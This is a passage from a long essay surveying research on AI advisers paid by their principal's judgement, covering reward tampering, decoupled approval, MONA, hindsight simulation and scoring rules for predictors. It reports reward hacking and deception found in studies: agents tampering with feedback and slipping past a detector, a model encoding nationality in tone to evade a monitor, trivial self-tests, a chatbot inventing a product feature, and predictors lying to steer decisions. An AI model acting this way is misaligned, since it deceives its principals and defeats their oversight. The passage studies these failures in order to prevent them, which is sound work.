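If the parents always agree, the process is uninfluenceable, because asking either one only reveals a fact that already holds. If they disagree and the child knows what each will say, the process is riggable, and the child can choose a goal by choosing which parent to ask. A principal runs the same risk if she lets her adviser pick which of two delegates will judge the plan. Even if the adviser doesn't know which delegate is more generous, its choice may still determine the standard used to judge the plan.

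An unriggable process can still allow serious manipulation. Suppose an agent is about to play chess, with a coin toss deciding its side, and gets a reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can press a switch so that it gets the reward if its opponent wins instead. The probability that the agent is rewarded for a white win is 50% either way, so the process is unriggable. The agent will press the switch, because losing is much easier than winning.

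(Armstrong and colleagues prove that any unriggable process has the same expected reward function as some uninfluenceable one, if we allow enough possible environments. The match can be artificial. For the child with independent parents, it can require that when both would say "banker", the child's true goal is 1.5 times the banker function minus half the doctor function.)

A riggable process can make the agent choose an action that is worse under every goal it might adopt. Suppose banking is worth 10 to a child with the banker's goal, medicine is worth 1 to a child with the doctor's goal, and the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". Asking the mother also reduces the child's reward by 1, whichever goal the child ends up with. The child still asks her, because that yields 10 − 1 = 9, while asking the father yields only 1. Yet asking the father ranks higher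 under both the banker's goal and the doctor's goal. Under an unriggable process, the best policy never sacrifices reward in this way.

Armstrong and colleagues also trained simple agents on a grid version of the problem, in which each step reduces the reward by 0.1. When both parents would have said "doctor", the agent avoided them. Until it asked, it could give the banker reward a weight of one half, so it went straight for the money, expecting a reward of about 4.9. Under the reward function either parent would have given it, the result was worth −0.1. An adviser in a similar position would avoid any reporter it expected to be strict.

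### Counterfactual reports

The same paper gives a general way to make a learning process uninfluenceable. The designers choose a default policy, and the agent maximises the reward function it would have learned by following that default. With "ask the mother" as the default, an agent that already knew her answer went directly to the money and earned 9.9, while an ordinary agent had to walk over and ask her first, and earned 9.5. When the parents' answers were independent, the ordinary agent asked the father because he was nearer. Judged by the mother's answer, it averaged 2.45, compared with 5.0 for the agent that used the default.

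For the share rule, the natural default is an adviser that stays silent. The adviser's reward should be a share of the value that the principal would have placed on the actual outcome if the adviser had never influenced her. It should not be a share of what she would have reported without advice, because she would then have chosen plan B and reported 50, and the adviser would get 5 whatever it recommended. If the uninfluenced principal knew all ten consequences of plan C, she would value it at 20. The adviser would then earn 2 from plan C and an average of 6 from plan A, so it would recommend A. Bribes, threats and changes to her preferences wouldn't help the adviser, because they wouldn't affect how she would have valued the outcome if she had never met it.

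That principal still needs to learn what happened. If she saw only the six good consequences the adviser chose to describe, she would say 90 too, so the record of the outcome needs separate protection.

Someone also has to estimate what the principal would have said. Everitt and colleagues argue that an agent can learn to make this estimate if the way she forms her judgements is stable, learnable, and the same in the actual and the imagined world. This is plausible for the first plan an adviser recommends. But after it has advised a company for ten years, perhaps nobody there will remember how they judged plans without it. The estimate is probably also least accurate for plans that would have changed the principal most.

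Payment makes this harder. An agent designed to maximise the counterfactual utility has a reason to estimate it correctly, but an adviser that wants its 10% is paid according to someone's estimate, so it gains by bribing or misleading whoever makes that estimate.

### Decoupled approval

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that draws two actions independently from the same policy at each step. The system carries out one and asks a supervisor how much she approves of the other, based on its likely consequences. Training then adjusts only the tendency to choose the action she was asked about. This method doesn't need to estimate a counterfactual.

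Suppose an adviser in training picks plan A half the time and plan C half the time, and that its supervisor, if uninfluenced, would give A a score of 60 and C a score of 20. Carrying out plan C lets the adviser add 70 to her next score. In ordinary training, she scores the plan that the adviser carried out, so A gets 60, C gets 90, and training favours C. With decoupled approval, the adviser carries out plan C in half of the cases where she scores A and in half of the cases where she scores C. Both averages therefore rise by 35, to 95 for A and 55 for C, and training favours A because it is still 40 ahead.

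Uesato and colleagues prove the general result for tampering that adds the same amount to every score. That amount depends on the action carried out, which is independent of the action scored, so on average it doesn't change the direction of training.

They tested the method in a simulated 3D room, where agents collected apples and the feedback took the form of blocks that an agent could push around. These are the results for the versions that used policy gradients, a standard training method, alongside an ordinary agent and one whose feedback was out of reach:

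| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average score on the task |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval of the action carried out | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Feedback out of reach | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from using approval at all, because an agent that looks only one step ahead has no reason to seek chances to tamper. Decoupling removed most of the remaining tampering. The researchers also penalized an ordinary agent whenever a trained detector noticed tampering. It learned to nudge the blocks a little at a time, which the detector often missed, and tampered in 84% of episodes. These figures come from two training runs per agent. A program that knew the task well supplied the approval, whereas a human supervisor would have to judge actions without ever seeing their results.

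The proof doesn't cover what Uesato and colleagues call *self-aggrandizing actions*, which raise the score only when the supervisor is asked about that same action. Plan C may well be one, since control over figures about plan C needn't make plan A look better. In that case, if the adviser carries out plan C with probability q, the average score for C is 20 + 70q, while A stays at 60. Training would therefore teach the adviser to avoid plan C if q starts below 4/7, or about 57%, and to keep choosing it if q starts higher. Uesato and colleagues suspect that their guarantee could extend to cases where such actions are rare enough.

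The method also depends on the reward being a training signal. Return to the case where plan C adds 70 to every score, and suppose the adviser wants payment and can choose q. Its average score is

60(1 − q) + 20q + 70q = 60 + 30q,

so at a 10% share it earns most, 9, by always choosing plan C. The training algorithm gives the adviser no credit for the effect of one action on the score of another, but an adviser that plans for payment takes that effect into account.

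Uesato and colleagues compare their approach to *counterfactual oracles*, question-answering systems whose developers never train them on an answer that the supervisor has seen. This works well for predictions, because people can check them against what happens without having read them first. It is harder to do with recommendations, because if nobody reads a recommendation, the principal will usually do something else, and the recommended action will have no outcome to value.

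### Idealised deliberation

A principal might also define utility by the judgement she would reach under better conditions than real life allows. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this general approach *indirect normativity*. In Arbital's *Indirect decision theory*, the utility of a possible world is how good the writer would judge it after an idealised process of reflection. Nobody has to list the utilities, because the definition refers to a process that would produce them.

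In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) tried to make such a definition precise by specifying code that would output the utility if someone ran it for an extremely long time. He claimed that the result was, as far as he knew, the first precise goal that wouldn't obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions, but he didn't consider it an adequate solution to controlling AI.

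Plan C has no effect on what an idealised principal would conclude. If she knew all ten consequences, and reflection didn't change her view of them, the plan would be worth 20 however cleverly the adviser presented it to the real principal. But nobody can run this idealised deliberation, so nobody can calculate the adviser's 10%. An AI that already wanted to maximise this utility could act on its best guess about it, but a paid adviser would again depend on a person or machine to make the guess, and would gain by influencing that guess.

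It is also uncertain whether an AI could reason well about a calculation that nobody can carry out, especially if the people in it differ greatly from anyone alive. The imagined people might also predict the AI's behaviour while deliberating. The AI could then gain by behaving in whatever way would lead them to choose a definition that is easy to satisfy. To prevent this, designers would have to ensure that the deliberation does not depend on the AI's choices.

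### Settlement by someone else

*Beyond Self-Resolution*, a 2026 preprint, proposes a more practical arrangement. A principal should let advice influence her decision, but should calculate each adviser's reward from a label that the adviser's own report can affect only through that decision. The paper calls this arrangement *settlement factorization*. The label might come from a later audit, a hidden test or the reports of other advisers.

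Complete separation is hard to achieve, so the paper measures the leakage, ε. This is roughly the most by which the adviser's report can change the probability of any set of labels. Let L be the difference between the highest and lowest possible payment, and let γ be the amount by which honest advice would pay better than any other advice if there were no leakage. Leakage can reduce this advantage by at most 2Lε. Half of the reduction comes from the adviser manipulating its own label, and half from pandering to an evaluator's biases. If the adviser also stands to gain up to D from the decision itself, honesty remains its best choice whenever

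γ > D + 2Lε.

With a 10% share, payments run from 0 to 10, so L is 10. Suppose ε is 0.1 and the adviser has no other interest in the decision. Leakage can then shift the comparison by at most 2. Plan A normally pays 4 more than plan C, so the adviser still recommends A over C. But plan A pays only 1 more than plan B, so to protect that choice too, the principal would have to get ε below 0.05. A large enough share can outweigh a fixed bribe from an outsider, but a larger share doesn't help when the adviser can sway the evaluator, because it increases L in the same proportion as the advantage of honesty.

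She can do better by settling some cases, chosen at random, in a way that the adviser can't affect. If she does this half the time, the leakage falls by half. When there are many possible labels, testing an evaluator from the outside can't establish that the leakage is small. The paper therefore recommends building in a limit on how far any one report can alter the evaluator's output, using *differential privacy*. Computer scientists use this technique to keep published statistics from revealing much about any one person. The paper also describes producing the label from a report drawn at random from a distribution fixed beforehand, instead of from the adviser's report. It proves that this gives any payment scheme an influence-free standard of comparison within a factor of two of the best one possible.

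Plan C is a hard case for this approach because the adviser prepares the figures once the principal has chosen the plan. If the evaluator accepts those figures as ordinary evidence, the label is 90, even though the recommendation affected it only through the principal's decision. The principal would have to treat the figures as part of the adviser's report and get her evidence elsewhere. She would also need an evaluator who knows what the outcome is worth to her, and the paper leaves the quality of evaluators and collusion between them as open problems.

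### What an insulated principal doesn't know

Procedures that prevent the adviser from influencing the principal can also exclude things she would want to take into account. Suppose a plan introduces a working schedule that nobody at her company has tried. She would value it at 30 beforehand and at 80 after a year, because she has learned what it is like, not because anyone persuaded her. A definition fixed in advance gives 30, and so does the judgement of a principal who never tried the schedule. The adviser therefore expects a reward of 3 from the schedule and 5 from plan B. It recommends plan B, which leaves her 30 worse off than she would have been with the schedule.

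Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that an agent following a counterfactual reward function may ignore a genuine correction from its user if he wouldn't have made that correction under the default policy. Armstrong and colleagues add that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while it runs. Designers of an uninfluenceable process must therefore do much of the work that reporting later was meant to avoid, such as settling in advance what counts as asking a parent.

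One could give the imagined principal the year's experience without the adviser's persuasion, but someone would then have to separate the two, and an adviser that runs the project supplies both. Uninfluenceable learning also doesn't stop an agent from seeking more information. Everitt and colleagues warn that the agent might forcefully interrogate its user to learn his preferences.

### When people's values change

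In the working schedule example, the principal's goals stayed the same while she learned how well the schedule served them. It is less clear what an adviser should do if the goals change. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study this case in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. (Micah Carroll is a computer scientist, not the economist who studied linear contracts.) In the paper's model, a person's evaluation of an action depends on their state of mind, including their preferences, beliefs and emotions, which the AI can change. The paper compares eight rules for deciding which evaluation should count and finds a serious drawback in each.

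In their main example, an AI can turn Bob into a believer in conspiracy theories by showing them to him. Bob currently doesn't want to be shown them, even if he later comes to believe them. Once he believed them, he would always want to see them. If each step is scored by Bob's view at the time, the first conspiracy theory scores −100 and each later one scores 100, so an AI that plans more than two steps ahead will convert him. If only his final view counts, much as in a later report, even an AI that plans a single step has reason to convert him. If his initial view counts, as it would under a definition fixed in advance, the AI leaves him alone. But if Bob had started as a believer, that AI would keep him one, and would convert him back if he began to doubt.

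One of the eight rules closely resembles a counterfactual report. It uses the views people would have held at each moment without the AI, so they can still change their minds by themselves. But it gives no weight to improvements in their values that they could make only with the AI's help, and those improvements may be the main reason to use an AI tutor or therapist.

Rewarding an AI according to the preferences a person would have had without it can leave that person miserable. Carroll and colleagues give an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, and without the AI he would go on wanting this without ever acting on it. The AI therefore motivates him to become a poet. He hates the life, but the AI keeps encouraging him because he would still want to be a poet if he had never tried it.

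Indirect normativity corresponds to a rule that evaluates everything by one privileged reward function. Carroll and colleagues don't object to this if the function is a good one, but choosing it requires deciding which of a person's possible selves is right.

Carroll and colleagues also propose a cautious rule, under which the AI may act only if every self the person could become would consider the result at least as good as if the AI had done nothing. Suppose the principal would choose plan B without advice, and plan C would change her values. Her present self values C at 20 and B at 50, so the rule excludes C. Now suppose the self that C would create values plan A at 45 and B at 50. The possibility of C then leads the rule to exclude A too, although her present self prefers A to B and the self that C would create may never exist. Carroll and colleagues accept that in many settings their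 rule may permit the AI only to do nothing.

Their examples are deliberately simple. They prove that each rule can fail but don't show how often it would fail with real people. The researchers are cautiously optimistic, since people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count. But the examples assume that the AI knows exactly how each self would judge every action, so more data about the principal wouldn't remove the difficulty.

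A better causal diagram would not solve this problem either. Carroll and colleagues point out that the influence in Bob's example may look desirable if the story changes but all the numbers stay the same. If the AI steered Bob toward music lessons that he dreads now and would love later, instead of conspiracy theories, many people would want it to go ahead. Both stories have the same causal diagram and the same rewards, so someone has to judge which kind of influence is welcome.

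## Whether to judge before or after the consequences are known

The principal also has to decide when to judge. She could report the utility on the day she hears the recommendation, a year after the plan ends, or at any time in between. Redwood Research's proposed deals with AI systems would delay the judgement for years. If she waits, she will see more of what the plan did, but the adviser will have more time to influence her and alter the records. And if the plan changes what she values, she will use her new values in a later report, as in the cases that Carroll and colleagues model.

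### Two errors that depend on the date

Suppose the principal reports t months after the recommendation. Her report is then

r(t) = u + I(t) + X(t),

where u is the true utility, I(t) is the error from consequences she doesn't know about yet, and X(t) is the error that the adviser's influence adds. The first error usually shrinks as t grows, while the second usually gets larger.

Here is an illustration with invented numbers. A plan is worth 35 to the principal, but its harmful effects appear only gradually, so a report after t months overrates it by 36/(t + 1). The adviser can raise the report by another 4 points a month. The total error is

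36/(t + 1) + 4t,

which is 36 on the day of the recommendation, 20 after two months, and 36 again after eight months. Two months is the best date. Suppose her reports on plan A are accurate and average 60. If she reports at once or after eight months, the adviser expects a report of 71 for the harmful plan and recommends it. If she reports after two months, it expects 55 and recommends plan A.

If the adviser could add 9 points a month, the best date would be after one month. Even then, the error would be 27, so the adviser would recommend the harmful plan whatever date she chose. If the adviser couldn't influence the report at all, she should wait as long as she can.

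The formula sets the adviser's influence at zero on the first day, which makes early judgement look safer than it is. The adviser has to describe a plan to recommend it, and the principal may have only that description to go on that day. In January 2025, two research teams proposed opposite remedies. One worried mainly about what an agent does between its first step and the final score, and the other about what it says before anyone has seen a result.

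### Approval before the consequences

In *MONA* (2025), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue for judging early. They distinguish single-step reward hacking from multi-step reward hacking, in which no step would be enough alone. For example, an agent might write very easy tests for a program and then write a bad program that passes them.

Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages this because it credits each step with the rewards that come later. Writing easy tests earns little by itself, but it makes the next reward easier to get. MONA, which stands for *myopic optimization with non-myopic approval*, removes the later rewards and replaces them with a forecast. In a situation s, training favours the action a with the highest value of

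rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a),

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the approval, an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. Training works as follows:

1. The agent attempts the whole task.
2. The overseer scores each step by how useful it seems for what comes next, without looking at what actually followed.
3. The developers cut the attempt into one-step episodes.
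4. An ordinary training algorithm strengthens the steps that scored well, so a later reward never adds to the credit for an earlier step.

The agent can still learn to carry out long plans, provided the overseer understands why each step is useful. Farquhar and colleagues use causal diagrams to prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards. But it does have an incentive to control the approval it gets for the present step, so it can still gain by persuading the overseer that a bad step is good.

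### The MONA experiments

In the first experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program. Another model scored the tests for correctness but not for how well they covered the problem, and the program's score depended on how many of the agent's own tests it passed. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was writing the same trivial test ten times. When the problem was to sort a list, it tested only a list already in order and submitted a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent got lower scores in training but did better on a separate set of good tests. Each method was run ten times with the same rewards, and the only difference was whether the program's score could influence how the agent learned to write tests.

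In the second experiment, an agent summarised a loan application without mentioning nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 point and a wrong one −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The ordinary agent scored higher, and a monitor looking for mentions of nationality found almost none.

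It had learned to convey nationality through tone. One applicant earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. When she was Welsh, the summary presented this as a favourable debt ratio, but when she was English, it warned that she had very little disposable income. Changing the nationality on the applications greatly reduced the ordinary agent's score and left the MONA agent's unaffected. (The monitor may not have taught the agent to hide nationality. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of it, and the agent still conveyed it through tone.)

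In the third experiment, Camera Dropbox, an agent on a small grid had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it saw a box go in, but the agent could block the camera with one box and score with both. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the rates from the original team's released data. In 91.5% of cases the ordinary agent blocked the camera and scored twice, and in 7.7% it did the task properly. With perfect approval, the MONA agent did the task properly 99.9% of the time and never cheated. Even an agent that always cheated at first stopped doing so under MONA.

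These experiments demonstrate the mechanism well, but the language-model tasks had only two steps, and the researchers designed all three settings to make multi-step cheating possible. They also built an auction in which they expected ordinary training to teach two agents to collude. The agents tried collusion and then dropped it, so the auction couldn't show whether MONA helps.

### When the overseer lacks foresight

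A MONA agent learns only what its overseer can recognise as useful. If she underrates plan A's chance of success and forecasts a utility of 40 instead of 60, training favours plan B, which gives the principal 10 less on average. If she had reported after each project instead, plan A's successes would have corrected her mistake.

Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which the Go-playing system AlphaGo made against Lee Sedol. Top players first thought it was a blunder and later called it brilliant, and an overseer scoring moves in advance would have discouraged it. In theory, the loss in performance comes entirely from the overseer's forecasts. If the overseer correctly predicts what an expert would achieve after each step, the MONA agent does at least as well as the expert, and if the overseer correctly predicts what the best possible player would achieve, the agent plays optimally.

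In Camera Dropbox, the researchers added random errors to the forecasts to see how much foresight the method needs. As the errors grew, an agent that looked only one step ahead failed more often. Letting it look several steps ahead restored its performance, but looking too far ahead brought back the cheating. Even with large errors, the agent performed well without cheating at some intermediate horizon.

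The principal could try to improve her forecasts by asking the adviser to explain its plan. That might raise her estimate for plan A from 40 to the correct 60, but it would also give the adviser a chance to mislead her. She could consult a prediction market instead, but she would have to word the question carefully. In the loan task, traders who noticed the hidden nationality might correctly predict a high reward for the summary, and using their prediction would reward the cheating.

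Cheating can return if the overseer replaces her forecast with a trial run. Farquhar and colleagues tested this by letting a fixed copy of the model make the loan decision and using its score as the approval, an idea they describe as related to decoupled approval. The agent learned to write summaries whose tone steered the fixed copy. At the extreme, an overseer who lets the whole plan run and then scores the result is doing ordinary reinforcement learning.

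Heath tried a more realistic overseer in 2026. One simple classifier estimated how likely each step was to belong to proper behaviour, another estimated the same for cheating, and Heath used the difference as the approval. In the best run the agent never cheated, but it did the task properly only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained these agents for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and ran most configurations only once. An agent that usually fails has few chances to cheat, so the result is weak evidence about safety. A classifier for cheating also needs labelled examples of cheating, whereas MONA's main attraction is that nobody has to recognise cheating.

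### Feedback after simulated consequences

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* for judging later. They point out that a person who rates advice immediately is rating her own prediction of how it will turn out, and the adviser can make that prediction too optimistic. Their method, *reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation*, shows her an outcome before she rates the advice. An AI model simulates the outcome because waiting for a real one would be slow and sometimes harmful.

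Most of the experiments took place in an imaginary online shop. A customer needed one particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and had to choose from three products. Only the chatbot could see the full specifications. The procedure ran as follows:

1. A language model playing the customer questioned the chatbot and decided what to buy, if anything.
2. A world model (an AI model that predicts what happens next) produced the outcome, such as whether the television met the customer's requirement.
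3. The simulated customer compared the service with that of a second shop, knowing how each purchase had turned out.
4. The researchers trained the chatbot on 10,000 of these comparisons.

For the comparison with immediate feedback, they left out the second step.

Buying nothing had a utility of 0, and buying an unsuitable product had a utility of −1. Buying a suitable one had a utility equal to the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. A Llama-2-7B chatbot trained on immediate feedback achieved an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but an average utility of −0.71, which is worse than if its customers had bought nothing. When the training feedback was instead given with partial information about outcomes, average satisfaction fell to 0.41 but average utility rose to 0.18.

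In one conversation, a chatbot trained on immediate feedback told a customer that a $1,010 television had 8K resolution, although the specifications didn't list that feature, and the customer bought the television. The chatbot trained with hindsight recommended a $1,438 set that did have 8K resolution. Hindsight training also improved utility for restaurant recommendations and course advice, where immediate feedback had reduced it.

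The team then tested two trained versions of Llama-3-8B on 200 people, who rated the service once after deciding and again after buyers learned whether their product was suitable:

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

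The first ratings would have given a developer almost no reason to prefer the better chatbot. The study used real participants, but their requirements and purchases were made up, and it took them about five minutes. The researchers told them the truth about the product, so the chatbot could not influence what they found out. The study therefore shows the benefit of reducing I(t) when X(t) is zero after the purchase.

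Liang and colleagues' theory makes the same simplification. If the evaluator sees N steps of consequences, the estimated difference in utility between two ways of advising is within

γᴺ⁺¹ × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

of the true difference. Here r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest possible rewards in one step, and γ, a number below 1, is how much each step counts relative to the one before. If γ is 0.9 and the rewards differ by at most 1, the bound falls from 9 with no hindsight to about 3.1 after 10 steps and 1.1 after 20. The bound has no term for an adviser that uses those 20 steps to change what the evaluator sees or values.

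### Who controls the simulation

In Liang and colleagues' experiments, the simulator can be the same AI model that gives the advice. They argue that this is acceptable even if its predictions are poor, as long as the developers withhold the conversation when it predicts the state of the world. Nothing the chatbot tells the customer can then make the simulated television better. Utility was 0.12 when they used the chatbot's own, weaker model as the simulator and 0.18 when they used the larger model.

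This protects the simulation from the adviser's words but doesn't make it accurate. In the shop, the specifications determined whether a product was suitable. For a company reorganisation, the simulator would have to predict the effects from general knowledge, and its errors could easily favour one plan over another.

The developers also need to keep control of the simulator during training. If the adviser and the simulator share a model and both change as it learns, the reward could strengthen a tendency to simulate good outcomes. An adviser that wants payment and knows that it will write the simulation has a more direct reason to make the outcome look good. A separate, fixed simulator removes these problems, but somebody has to check it.

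The people in the simulation may be unrealistic too. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026) examined language models playing students with particular misconceptions. Corrections aimed at the right misconception changed the models' behaviour hardly any more than mismatched ones did, because after feedback the models tended to abandon the role and solve the problem again. A model playing a principal could likewise respond to an outcome as a capable model would, instead of as she would. Liang and colleagues compared their simulated customer with 30 people in each of ten shopping scenarios. It preferred the same shop as the majority every time, and its purchases matched people's 95% of the time. These results are reassuring about simulating judgments of purchases such as televisions, but less so about simulating judgments of plans that people need years to assess.

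### The same bad advice under both methods

Suppose an adviser tells a company to cut maintenance and assures the manager that the machines will be fine. This plan, plan E, saves 70 in the first year, but breakdowns cost 50 in the second, so it is worth 20. If the manager believes the adviser, she forecasts 70 for plan E and 60 for plan A, and MONA would reinforce the bad recommendation. Farquhar and colleagues accept that their method can't prevent this kind of failure, because the adviser needs only one misleading answer. If the manager understood the machines, she would forecast 20 for plan E, and MONA would favour plan A.

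Hindsight would reveal the problem with plan E if the simulation covered the second year. If the simulation stopped after one year, it would show savings of 70 and no breakdowns, so the manager would approve the plan with more confidence than before.

Farquhar and colleagues reply to Liang's team that hindsight feedback reintroduces multi-step reward hacking, citing the fixed copy in the loan task. I think the two sets of results are compatible. In the shop, the evaluator's verdict matched the customer's real interests much more closely after she saw the outcome than before. In the loan task, the final score wrongly rewarded decisions based on nationality, and better information about that score helped the agent cheat. A principal should therefore judge late if she can trust what she will see at the end, and early if she trusts her forecast more than records the agent could have altered.

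Plan C is the second kind of case. It is worth 20, but it puts the adviser in charge of the figures, which will make the principal report 90. What she would say depends on more than the date:

| What the principal judges | Value she gives plan C |
|---|---|
| Her forecast of its real consequences | 20 |
| Her forecast of what she will later report | 90 |
| The real outcome, seen through the adviser's figures | 90 |
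| A simulation of its real consequences | 20 |
| A simulation of the figures the adviser would supply | 90 |

The 20s are based on the assumption that the forecast and the simulation are accurate. With either one, training favours plan A. Early approval therefore works against plan C only if she asks what the plan will do for her, and hindsight simulation works only if it does not rely on the adviser's figures.

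Early approval has another drawback if the reward is a payment. Suppose the principal pays 10% of her forecast when she accepts the recommendation. The adviser can't raise that payment by slanting the figures later, although good figures might make her more generous on the next project. But it gets 6 for plan A even if it privately knows the plan will fail. She pays it for recommending what she already believes is good, whereas the share rule was meant to reward it for using knowledge she lacks.

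The principal could also judge more than once. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) argues that ratings collected during a conversation can mislead when consequences come later, and calls for methods that track how people's judgements change. If she recorded a forecast of 20 for plan C and later reported 90, she could look for an independent fact that explained the rise. She would still have to decide which figure sets the reward. Basing the reward on the lower figure would stop the adviser from gaining by plan C, but would also lead the adviser to reject the new working schedule, which she learns to value only by trying it.

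## Choosing from competing predictions instead of paying for utility

Hudson's alternative removes utility from the reward. AI systems predict what each available action would lead to, the principal chooses the action whose predicted outcome she prefers, and the systems then receive a score for accuracy. She doesn't have to write down a utility function or report how well things went.

A prediction can change the outcome it predicts, which researchers call *performative prediction*. Hudson imagines a hospital that gives extra care to any patient whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. Some patients have a 90% risk without the extra care and a 20% risk with it. If the predictor reports 90%, the hospital gives the extra care and the prediction is badly wrong. The predictor scores best by reporting exactly 70%, which doesn't trigger the extra care and isn't far from the 90% risk that remains.

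The hospital could instead ask for *conditional predictions*, one for the risk with extra care and one for the risk without it. Each is made for a fixed choice of care, so neither can change its own outcome. But the hospital can test only the prediction for the option it chooses. Suppose the true risk is 20% with extra care and 90% without it. If the predictor reports the 90% correctly but claims that the risk with care is 95%, the hospital withholds the care and never tests the false prediction. The predictor then scores better on average than if it had been honest. With care, there would have been an 80% chance of avoiding the event, and an outcome with a 90% chance is easier to predict than one with an 80% chance.

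### Why one predictor is not enough

Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that no symmetric scoring rule solves this problem for a principal who consults one predictor and always takes the action with the best prediction. A scoring rule is symmetric if swapping the names of two outcomes wouldn't change the reward. An asymmetric rule gives larger rewards for some outcomes than for others, so someone would again have to say how good each outcome is.

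Their example has two actions, one that succeeds 50% of the time and one that succeeds 25% of the time. The predictor receives the logarithm of the probability it gave to whatever happened. If it is honest, the principal takes the better action and the predictor expects ln 0.5, or about −0.69. If it claims that the better action succeeds only 20% of the time, she takes the other one. It has predicted that one honestly, so it expects

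0.25 × ln 0.25 + 0.75 × ln 0.75 ≈ −0.56.

The lie halves her chance of success, and nobody finds out, because she never tries the action it was about.

Other symmetric scores fail too. When the only outcomes are success and failure, a symmetric rule gives an honest predictor the same average score for an action that succeeds 10% of the time as for one that succeeds 90% of the time. If the rule also strictly rewards honesty, an action that succeeds half the time gets a lower average score than either. Under Brier's score, for example, the average is 0.82 for the 10% and 90% actions and 0.5 for the 50% action. A predictor that knows of a 50% action and a 10% action therefore scores higher on average if the principal takes the worse one.

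Asymmetric rules can work. Chen and Kash (2011), in *Information Elicitation for Decision Making*, give one for a principal who maximises expected utility. If U is the expected utility that the prediction implies for the chosen action, and u(ω) is the utility of what actually happened, the predictor receives

2U × u(ω) − U².

This is twice the simplest of Oesterheld and Conitzer's rules, in which the adviser buys shares at a rising price, so the principal is back to putting a number on her utility. (Chen and Kash say that the rule strictly rewards an honest prediction for the chosen action. With more than two outcomes, Oesterheld and Conitzer's theorem means that this holds only for the expected utility.)

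### Choosing at random

The principal can avoid using utilities if she is willing to take an inferior action sometimes. Chen and Kash show that a scoring rule can strictly reward honest predictions about every action if she always gives each action some chance of being chosen. In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues do this by dividing the usual accuracy score by the probability she had assigned to the action she took.

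Suppose she takes plan A 99% of the time and plan B 1% of the time. Under Brier's score, an honest forecast earns 0.52 on average for plan A and 1 for plan B. After the division, the predictor expects

0.99 × (0.52 / 0.99) + 0.01 × (1 / 0.01) = 1.52.

The probabilities cancel, so the AI gains nothing by persuading its principal to take plan B more often, while a false forecast for either plan lowers the total.

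They cancel only if every action has a nonzero chance of being chosen, including the terrible ones. Suppose one plan would bankrupt the company, with a utility of −10,000. A 1% chance of taking it lowers the principal's expected utility by about 100, which is more than plan A is worth. A 0.01% chance lowers it by only about 1, but she then has to multiply the score by 10,000 whenever she takes that plan. Chen and colleagues show that her worst-case payment has no limit if the probability of any action can be arbitrarily close to zero. Hudson adds that people often can't commit to taking a sufficiently bad action, and may not know the exact probabilities with which they choose. In machine learning, tiny probabilities also require enormous amounts of training data.

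The same drawback arises in a *decision market*, where traders take turns revising a shared forecast for each action and are rewarded for improving it. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a manager wants to hire whichever of two developers is more likely to finish a project on time. The market gives them chances of 60% and 80%, but a trader knows that the first figure should be 70%. If he only corrects that figure, the manager still hires the second developer and he earns nothing. He does better to also push the second developer's figure below 70%, so that the manager hires the first and he is rewarded for his correction. Chen and colleagues prove that a decision market can make honesty strictly best only if every action has some chance of being chosen.

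Choosing actions at random isn't enough by itself to make honest forecasting the best strategy. Chen and Kash describe a market in which the principal chooses each action with probability proportional to its forecast success rate. Under the scoring rule they try, a trader who agrees with the current forecasts of 80% for one action and 70% for the other does best by changing both to 75%, so the principal can no longer tell which action is better.

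### Scoring predictors against each other

Hudson's solution is to use at least two predictors and subtract from each one's score the average score of the others. With n predictors, predictor i receives

Sᵢ = s(pᵢ, ω) − (1 / (n − 1)) × Σ s(pⱼ, ω),

where the sum runs over the other predictors. Here pᵢ is predictor i's forecast for the action that the principal took, ω is the outcome, and s is an ordinary accuracy score such as Brier's. If there are two predictors, X and Y, then X receives its own score minus Y's and Y receives the reverse. The total is always zero.

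An action that is easy to predict raises both accuracy scores, so the gain cancels out. When X and Y are both honest, each has an expected reward of zero whether the principal takes plan A or plan B, so neither has an incentive to favor one plan.

The principal also needs a way to handle disagreement. In Hudson's main version she is *optimistic*, meaning she judges each action by its most favourable forecast and takes the action that looks best. Suppose X says plan A has only a 40% chance of success, to steer her to plan B, while Y honestly says 60%. She uses Y's figure and takes plan A. Under the Brier score X averages 0.44 and Y averages 0.52, so X loses 0.08 and Y gains 0.08. If both had said 40%, she would have taken plan B and both would have received zero. Either could then have gained 0.08 by honestly saying 60%.

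Hudson's theorem says that in any equilibrium (a set of forecasts that neither predictor can gain by changing alone) the principal takes the best action and both predictors are honest about it. For two predictors with the same beliefs, the proof goes as follows:

1. *Both expect zero.* If X is honest about every action, its average accuracy is at least as high as Y's, whatever the principal does. X can therefore always secure zero or more, and so can Y. Since the scores add up to zero, both must expect exactly zero in equilibrium.
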